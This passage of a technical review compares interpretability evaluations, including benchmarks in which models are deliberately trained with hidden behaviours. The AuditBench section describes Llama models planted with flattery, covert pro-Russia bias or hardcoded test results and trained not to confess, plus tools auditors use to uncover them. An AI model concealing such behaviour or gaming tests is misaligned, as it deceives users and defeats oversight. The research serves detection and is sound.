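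MIB's method of swapping features may put autoencoders at a further disadvantage. An autoencoder never reconstructs a vector perfectly, and MIB leaves the reconstruction error from the base run in place. Swapping every feature therefore still leaves part of the base vector behind, whereas a mask on raw dimensions can select the whole vector. This could explain why the best autoencoder score for the position variable in Gemma's MCQA task is only 65%, while swapping the full vector gives 77%. Another possible explanation is that training found a poor mask, since it has to choose among thousands of features and MCQA has few examples. Reporting the score for a swap of all autoencoder features would show how much the reconstruction error matters.

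The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that when an autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. A single dictionary per model is therefore a small sample, and few comparisons account for this. Barez and colleagues also describe work from 2026 in which independent component analysis, a much older statistical method, performed about as well as autoencoders, so autoencoders' lack of a clear advantage isn't limited to MIB.

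Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concept is known and autoencoders for open-ended exploration. MIB's variable track covers only known concepts, because every team knows which variable to find. If an autoencoder revealed an unexpected variable in the addition task that predicted the model's answers better than the carry does, it would get no credit.

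## What do models with deliberately planted behaviour show?

Researchers can give an explanation to an investigator, usually another language model, and measure what the investigator can then predict or discover about the network. They don't have to fix the unit or the variable in advance, and they can compare explanations in different formats, such as a graph, a list of features and a table of importance scores, as long as the investigator can read them.

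To grade the investigator, researchers need to know the right answer, so they train models to show a chosen behaviour. These are often called model organisms. Researchers know the mechanism inside the InterpBench networks, but for model organisms they know only the behaviour.

### Predicting decisions from ten examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input describes ten named fields (the car's colour, price, condition and so on), and the planted rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A tree with two fields might accept used cars under $30,000 and new cars under $60,000. They kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

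The models also differ in the reasons they give. A third of them learned to state the true reason after each answer, and another third learned to answer without a reason. The rest learned to state a false reason, taken from a tree that shares no field with the true one. This design addresses a weakness in other evaluations. If a model reveals its rule when asked, an investigator with an interpretability tool may succeed just by asking, and the success is then wrongly credited to the tool.

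For each model, the researchers recorded ten decisions on random inputs. GPT-5.1 used them to write a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those 90 on which the rule's prediction matches the model's decision, so guessing scores about 50%. In the black-box baseline, GPT-5.1 was given only the ten decisions. In each of the other conditions, it was also given one extra piece of information computed on the same ten inputs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

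| Addition | What GPT-5.1 sees | No reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Stated reason | the model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | importance of each field, from modified gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | importance of each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
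| Logit lens | tokens the model would output if a middle layer were the last | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder features | influential features with written descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | graph of features from input to output | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the model's stated reason works better than any tool when the reason is true, but slightly worse than ignoring it when the reason is false. Only the two gradient tools beat the baseline in all three columns, RelP by 3.7 to 6.4 points and plain gradients by just under 3. The other tools never gain more than half a point.

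Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the written rule names the right fields. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named fields that are right) and recall (the share of right fields that the rule names). A rule that names two of the three right fields and no others has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. On the models without reasons, RelP raised F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, and accuracy by 4.7 points.

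The difference comes from thresholds. A tree with four fields has 15 branching points, and ten examples are too few to work out the threshold at each one, even for an investigator who knows which fields matter. On these trees, RelP improved F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6.

Pando's design suits gradient attribution unusually well. Every possible cause appears in the input under its own name, so adding up the gradient scores of a field's words gives almost exactly what the investigator needs. Most hidden behaviours don't come with a list of ten candidate causes. The other tools' poor results are more informative than gradient attribution's success, because those tools failed on a fairly easy problem.

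### Discovering a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task, in which the investigator has to find out what is unusual about a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or hardcoding the expected results of software tests. They planted each behaviour in some versions with chat transcripts that demonstrate it and in others with synthetic documents that describe it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger training method to stop the model from confessing.

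The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. Each of these tools uses an auxiliary language model to write many varied prompts and returns all the answers, without looking inside the model being investigated. The same prompting techniques did no better than chat when used without the auxiliary model.

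White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models given the stronger training, they averaged between 3 and 4 points below chat. A tool can lower the success rate by giving the investigator false leads. One tool steers the model towards honesty, and the steered model often admits to faults it doesn't have. With this tool, the success rate fell to 22.3%.

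Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between finding evidence and using it the "tool-to-agent gap". In the model that hardcodes test results, an autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

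AuditBench ranks tools as an investigator would receive them, so its ranking is useful for choosing a tool but less informative about the quality of an explanation. The tools also have unequal resources. The best ones use a second language model and many new queries, whereas the autoencoder tool reports features from a fixed set of 50 prompts. Pando gives every tool the same ten inputs, so it is the fairer comparison of what the tools extract.

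### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

The investigator's success in AuditBench depends heavily on the model's training. Averaged over tools, its success rate ranged from 51.3% on models trained on documents, with the weaker method of training them not to confess, to 22.2% on models trained on transcripts, with the stronger method. However, some of these models may also show their behaviour more often, which would make it easier to find.

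Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They took two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and planted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the model versions with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all the OLMo versions ended up within six percentage points of a reference version.

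Six of the methods add the behaviour to a finished model by training it on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. Training on preference pairs, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The seventh method, integrated DPO, puts the planted examples into the model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. Szablewski and colleagues consider this more realistic because unwanted behaviours would normally arise during ordinary training.

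They then applied four tools, mostly to the difference between the planted model's activations and those of the model it came from. Besides steering and the logit lens, they used the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes between layers, and activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words. For the two lenses, a judge picks out the tokens related to the behaviour among the 100 most probable, and the score is their average total probability. These are the logit lens results for the submarine models based on OLMo:

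| Training method | Military prompts with submarines in the answer | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the lowest-scoring model's output mentions submarines most often. Anyone who tested the logit lens only on the last model would conclude that it works very well.

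The ranking of training methods also depends on the behaviour, tool and base model, so no simple correction would make the scores comparable. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended for making planted behaviour harder to read, lowered activation oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Integrated DPO was more consistent, giving the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with every behaviour and both base models.

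Random variation in training is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the training for the baking behaviour with the data in two other orders, most scores barely changed. But tools already found little in the baking models, so repeating the training for the submarine models would be a stronger check.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by the planted models or by models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour. Students always had a different base model from their teachers. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. For students of DPO teachers, the figure was 5.6%. One possible reason is that the original training data has an unusual style that leaves traces in the activations, whereas students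 learn the behaviour from more ordinary text.

Distilled models are therefore an easy way to make a benchmark harder. It is less clear whether they also make it more realistic, because nobody knows how readable a naturally acquired behaviour of the same strength would be. Until this is known, a tool's results across many training methods are more useful than its score on the model that seems most realistic.

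### Damage from planting a behaviour

Training can also change parts of a model that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compare each planted model with its original on general knowledge, chat quality, reasoning style and activations. They measure reasoning style by asking a language model to distinguish between the two models' worked answers to school maths problems.

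They tested 80 of the Pando car-buying models that give no reasons. Relative to the original Gemma, these models scored 85.7% on chat quality and 46.7% on reasoning style, where 100% means that the judge can't tell them apart. Retraining with the same rules using DPO repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat scores improved most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando.

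Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar relationship in 19 models from the *Lottery*, where the logit lens revealed more in models with better general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This seems to conflict with the finding that the more realistic integrated training often makes behaviours harder to read, but the two studies measure different aspects of realism, namely how the behaviour got into the model and how much of the original model survived. The 19 models also cover three behaviours of very different strength, which could account for some of the correlation.

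The researchers also trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three biases on medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-bias models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-bias models with better chat quality (−0.40). All these results are correlations, and they don't support a general rule that undamaged models are easier or harder to read.

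They do support measuring the damage and limiting it. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over training directly on target answers, and advise against mixing in general chat data by default. In their experiments, chat data changed how the models reasoned, for example by making them use more bullet points. They also average the weights of the original and planted models:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

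In one age-bias model, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Lowering $q$ further brought the model closer to the original and raised its medical accuracy from 82% to as much as 97% of the original's level. However, at $q = 0.6$ and below, the bias was too weak to count as planted.

### Separating the explanation from the investigator

An investigator's score depends on the explanation, the investigator's skill and, in most of these studies, a judge's errors. Researchers can subtract a baseline if they keep the investigator and prompts the same, but the difference still depends on what that investigator could do without help.

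Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ the ten observed decisions, $V$ the stated reason if there is one, and $W$ the tool's output. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the highest accuracy that any investigator could reach, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

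The term $I$ is the information the tool adds about the answer beyond everything else the investigator has. If a tool adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If it adds nothing, the gain is zero. But this limit holds only for a perfect investigator. GPT-5.1 may miss a pattern in the ten decisions, and a tool that only points out the pattern would raise GPT-5.1's score without adding any information.

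One of Pando's baselines is a simple program that generates 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and has them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% on models with no reason, 76.3% with true reasons and 78.5% with false ones, without access to the models' internals. That beats GPT-5.1's baseline in all three cases, roughly matches plain gradients, and comes within 0.2 points of RelP on the models with false reasons. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Still, part of the gain credited to gradients could have come from better reasoning about the same ten decisions.

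The program was worse at identifying the right fields. On models with no reason, its F1 was 68.0%, compared with 73.6% for gradients and 78.4% for RelP, so the gradient tools probably do add information. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by analysing the tools' raw scores without an investigator. After accounting for which field it was and its value, whether a field belongs to the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19% in those of plain gradients. It explained at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the autoencoder tools, so a more skilful investigator could have done little with their scores. For autoencoders, however, the analysis counts features whose written description mentions the field, so poor descriptions could have hidden a useful signal.

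Another check is to change the investigator. Wang, Bau and Wallace tried five open-weight models as investigators on three of their medical models and compared them with GPT-5. With GPT-5 as the investigator, the three medical models' scores differed by up to 1.67 points on a scale of 1 to 5. With Llama 3.3 70B, all three got the same score, so a benchmark that relied on it would have shown no difference between them. The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, which came closest to GPT-5. Running the full comparison with several investigators would show whether the ranking of tools depends on which one is used.

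Repeated runs also matter when comparing methods. An AI coding agent searching for a better Pando investigator noticed that the same program could score 83.5% on four models in one run and 77.3% in the next. That 6.2-point gap is larger than RelP's average lead over the baseline on models with no reason.

### Errors by the judge

Pando's accuracy score only compares yes-or-no answers, so it needs no judge. In the other studies, a language model judges whether a description matches the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how often such a judge passes a wrong answer by applying the judge for one behaviour to models with a different planted behaviour. For activation oracles, the upper bound on this rate was 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other. For autoencoders, only one of twelve models scored above the noise level found by the same kind of check, and the researchers left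 autoencoders out of their main results.

This control catches judges that accept a description of the wrong topic, but not those that accept a nearly correct one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that preserved the meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that human annotators said should change it. Audit reports may be easier to judge than scientific claims, but a judge with this weakness could accept "treats Asian patients differently" as a match for "chooses lower doses for Asian patients". Testing the judge on pairs of descriptions that differ in one detail would measure this weakness directly.

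### Explanations of different sizes

An investigator can read explanations at any granularity, but the comparison between them is still uneven. In Pando, RelP's output ends with a single importance score for each of the ten fields, and GPT-5.1 reads in its prompt that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule. The circuit-tracing graph describes individual features and their connections. Even after removing features unrelated to the fields, Zhong and colleagues had to cut the graph to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input.

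The graph may have scored low because it lacks the relevant information or because GPT-5.1 couldn't find that information among so much detail. To tell these apart, researchers could add up the graph's connection weights for each field and give GPT-5.1 the resulting ten numbers in the same format as RelP's. If the score rose to RelP's level, the problem would be the graph's presentation. If it stayed at the baseline, the graph, or at least this summary of it, would contain little that helps predict the model's decisions.

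## Can several different explanations all pass the same test?

A benchmark can rank two explanations only if they get different scores. In very small networks, researchers can list all the candidate explanations and count how many score perfectly. Language models are too large for that, but researchers can build rival explanations, or repeat one search under slightly different conditions and compare the results.

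### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible subnetwork with all other parts removed and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read its neurons as simpler gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm, such as "a or b, but not both", and searched groups of neurons for places that could hold its intermediate results. They kept the alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Neither search gave a single answer:

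| What they held fixed | What could still vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the behaviour | the circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| one circuit | the gate that each neuron computes | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| the behaviour | the algorithm | both algorithms they tried had perfect alignments |
| one algorithm | its location in the network | several locations each, 159 alignments in total |

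A network that computes XOR, small enough to check by hand, shows where extra readings come from. Its hidden units are $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, and its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, where anything above 0.25 counts as a 1. Across the four inputs, $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the OR reading can explain the XOR output, because $h_2$ is already an AND gate, and two AND gates can't separate the input 0, 0 from the input 0, 1.

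If we add a neuron $h_3$ identical to $h_1$ and have each contribute half as much to the output as $h_1$ did alone, the network computes the same function as before. But three explanations now fit all four inputs: both neurons are OR gates, only $h_1$ is, or only $h_3$ is.

Larger networks have more spare neurons and far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

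When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

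However, the counts overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit usually stays perfect when a harmless connection is added, and each such variant counts as another circuit. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, although a network may well hold the same quantity in two places. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms both reached an IIA of 1 in the same network, so they would tie on a leaderboard based on IIA.

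### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

The alignments in the XOR network used groups of neurons as they were. Researchers who study language models usually rewrite the activations in new coordinates first, which gives them more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with complete freedom, the test has no content. If the alignment map may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

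1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail because some models have outputs that no activation can produce, but this seems rare in practice.

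The two-digit addition task shows why the theorem holds. Suppose someone claims that a layer contains the carry. By the second assumption, the activations at that layer identify the input, so the map can compute the carry from the input and write it into one new coordinate. The other coordinates record the input.

Replacing the carry in 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, gives the coordinates "carry 0, input 17 + 25". No real input produces this combination, so the map's designer can translate it back into any unused activation vector. The third assumption guarantees a vector that makes the network answer 32, as the carry hypothesis predicts. If the designer does this for every such combination, IIA is 100%, regardless of how the network actually adds. For an algorithm with several steps, the proof builds the map layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to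 store the earlier variables.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anybody could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from raw neurons through linear maps (used in distributed alignment search, DAS) to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. Their first task extends the four-bit example from earlier, with a short vector in place of each bit. With linear maps, the two equality variables were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in the first, which would normally suggest that the information is mainly in the early layers. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

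They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification (IOI), using an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task during training. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. A model with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the map must have learned the task. This result also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

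The exception was an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first input vector as its variable. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for this variable, so the low IIA isn't evidence that the network lacks it.

These results strengthen Arad and colleagues' warning about the BlackboxNLP shared task, that a flexible function could compute a variable instead of finding it in the network. MIB requires the map to be invertible but doesn't require it to be linear, so its rules would allow a reversible network like the ones used in these results.

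### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Circuits need no alignment map, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them. But they do have the other problem found in the XOR network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows this in language models that are too large to search completely. In the paper's main task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The rule is the same whichever words the letters stand for.

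The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition with words from all four. They ran the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

In every model, two circuits for the same frequency band share more of their edges than two circuits for different bands, which at first suggests that the models have separate circuits for rare and common words. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. To find out whether the differences between circuits matter, the researchers built a core circuit from the edges that all five conditions share. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

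| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that ACDC found only for rare words help almost as much with common words, and vice versa. Adding the same number of random edges gains only 1 to 3 points. Most of these band-specific edges appeared in just one of the three runs for their band, so they look more like accidents of the search than parts of a mechanism specific to that band.

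The search is just as variable when the band stays the same. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three runs. Yet each circuit did about as well on the words from another run as on the words from its own. The likely reason is redundancy. If several routes can carry the same information, ACDC can delete any of them as long as one remains, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps.

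This also affects how researchers should combine circuits. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions reach only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, because different runs keep different routes. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between those shared by all five and the full circuit.

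However, one circuit can replace another without the reverse being true. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words score 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for common words score only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper's explanation, which seems plausible, is that the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

The paper's interchange interventions are weaker support than they look. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, every model except the smallest gave the copied answer at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where copying worked best, which is close to the output in most of the models. By that layer the vector may already hold the answer, so the result shows that answers have the same format in all bands, but it is little evidence of how the model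 computed them.

As a better check, the researchers tested whether these methods can detect two mechanisms when there really are two. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another means it should answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. In all six, ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

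So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the researchers ran fewer kinds of test and got results similar to those for copying. They did not look for differences at particular token positions or in features within a component, so rare words could still have their own mechanism at that level.

This non-uniqueness is milder than the XOR network's. The circuits have different edges but seem to carry out the same copying algorithm. A benchmark that scored circuits by their overlap with one reference circuit would penalise differences that hardly affect the behaviour.

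### Restricting the map or charging for it

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof's construction then fails, because a linear map can't assign an arbitrary vector to each input. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps had a high IIA only once the model had learned the IOI task, as they should in a useful test.

Geiger and colleagues make this choice part of the definition. In their account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, the claim is always relative to a class of permitted maps. They illustrate the problem with a circuit that takes four bits, $A_1$ to $A_4$. One variable, $D_1$, records whether the first two bits match. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four bits in a single step. Nothing in this circuit separately compares $A_3$ with $A_4$. But an invertible map can define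 a new variable

$$B_2 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_1 = D_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is 1 exactly when $A_3$ and $A_4$ match. In the new variables, the circuit compares each pair separately and then compares the results. To change $B_1$, which stands for the first comparison, without changing $B_2$, an experimenter would have to set $D_1$ and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$. No linear function of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives $B_2$, so a benchmark restricted to linear maps would rule out this translation.

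A benchmark that accepts only linear maps would miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in this way. When they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linearly encoded causal variable, so the restriction may matter little in practice, though the benchmark could never show that this is wrong.

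Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues found their rival alignments without mixing neurons. Sutter and colleagues found cases where a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

Another option is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that the complexity of the simplest map that works is some evidence of what the model has learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached that level only later.

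The difficulty is setting the price. Suppose a benchmark scores each entry by

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{IIA} - \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the map and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit. Say a linear map has an IIA of 0.90 and a complexity of 1, and a non-linear map has an IIA of 0.97 and a complexity of 3. The linear map wins if $\lambda$ is above 0.035 and loses if it is below, so the organisers would pick the winner when they picked $\lambda$. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it. A benchmark could avoid choosing $\lambda$ by publishing the best IIA at each level of complexity, but it would then have a curve for each method and often no overall winner.

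### New inputs and new interventions

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs a separate entry for every input. Testing on new inputs should expose a map like that, and to some extent it does. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different ones, IIA was low.

But the maps in their main experiments, including those for random models, had also passed a test on new data. The test sentences were new but reused names from the training data. A benchmark therefore has to hold back whole categories of input, such as names, sentence patterns or ranges of numbers. Even this can't rule out a map that computes the variable by a general rule, as the map does for the four-bit network whose hidden layer only copies its inputs.

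Researchers can also add interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. For example, three readings of the XOR network with the duplicate neuron fit its behavior on ordinary inputs. If we run the network on the input 0, 0 and replace only $h_3$ with its value on the input 0, 1, which is 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.5, which counts as a 1. If $h_3$ were an AND gate, its value would be 0 for both inputs and the swap would change nothing, so this reading is wrong. The same swap on $h_1$ rules out the reading where $h_1$ is the AND gate. The remaining reading, with two OR gates, also predicts every other swap correctly.

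Interchange interventions therefore rule out many explanations that fit the ordinary behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues' 159 alignments had already passed all of these interventions, and two explanations with an IIA of 1 must predict the same result for any experiment that both cover. Separating them requires more than IIA. Méloux and colleagues suggest using more of the theory of causal abstraction, so that an explanation also has to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The later measure, Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), does much of this by disturbing unmapped variables and comparing intermediate ones. Applying CAE to the 159 alignments would show how many it rules out.

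Some competing explanations may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

### Scoring equivalent explanations together

If explanations are used only for prediction, researchers don't have to choose between those that make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this a defensible position, as long as researchers state what they want an explanation to do. A benchmark could then give full credit to any of several equivalent explanations, but its organisers would need a way to decide which explanations are equivalent.

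*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends testing each circuit under the conditions where researchers found the others. It also recommends running the search at least three times and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This removes much of the noise from a single run, but it can't show whether two circuits that do equally well also compute the answer in the same way.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm estimates whether two networks share an interpretation, without anyone having to say what it is.

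It starts by making variants of each network, by changing components that don't matter for the task. A variant should have the same interpretation as the original. The algorithm then checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to the first network than the second network is, and does the same with the roles reversed. Distance here depends on how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's. After $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, with $s$ the number of times the variant was closer, the score is

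$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is near 1. If the variant is always closer, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0. If the variant is closer in 17 of the 20 comparisons from 10 rounds, congruity is 0.3.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, and they made 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. That would be useful for a benchmark, because a nearly right explanation could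 get partial credit.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task, where earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier work, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. Two models from different families that are known to use the same algorithm would be a better control. The method also depends on knowing which components don't matter. For IOI, they took this from the published circuits, so an error in those circuits would carry over into the variants.

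They also prove limits on how far the similarity of activations can stand in for the similarity of interpretations. If the activations differ by $d$, then the distance $\varepsilon$ between the two interpretations satisfies

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}.$$

The two $\delta$ terms measure how imperfectly each network's activations represent its output, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. $L$ measures how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the activations. With $d = 0.5$, $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.05$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the interpretations are at least 0.15 apart. Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations if the other terms are small.

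Similar activations are not always good evidence that two interpretations are equivalent. One upper bound on the distance between interpretations includes a term for each interpretation called compression, the largest distance between any two networks that implement it. A detailed interpretation allows little variation, so its compression is low and similar activations are good evidence of equivalence. Very different networks can implement a coarse interpretation, such as a three-step algorithm, so its compression is high and the bound permits a large distance even when the activations match.

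*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure, tensor similarity, for deciding whether two parts of a model carry out the same computation. Measures like these compare networks or their parts, so to use one on a leaderboard, the organisers would first have to turn each submitted explanation into networks that implement it, as Sun and Toneva did with their six algorithms. That is feasible for a short program, but a list of attention heads doesn't specify what the heads compute, so the organisers wouldn't know which network to build.

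## What would put coarse and fine explanations on equal terms?

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers usually prefer the smallest. That rule is fair only if the benchmark measures size in a way that doesn't favour one kind of unit. The tests must also be equally strict for every explanation, and the methods that produced the explanations need comparable data and computing time.

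### The price of a node

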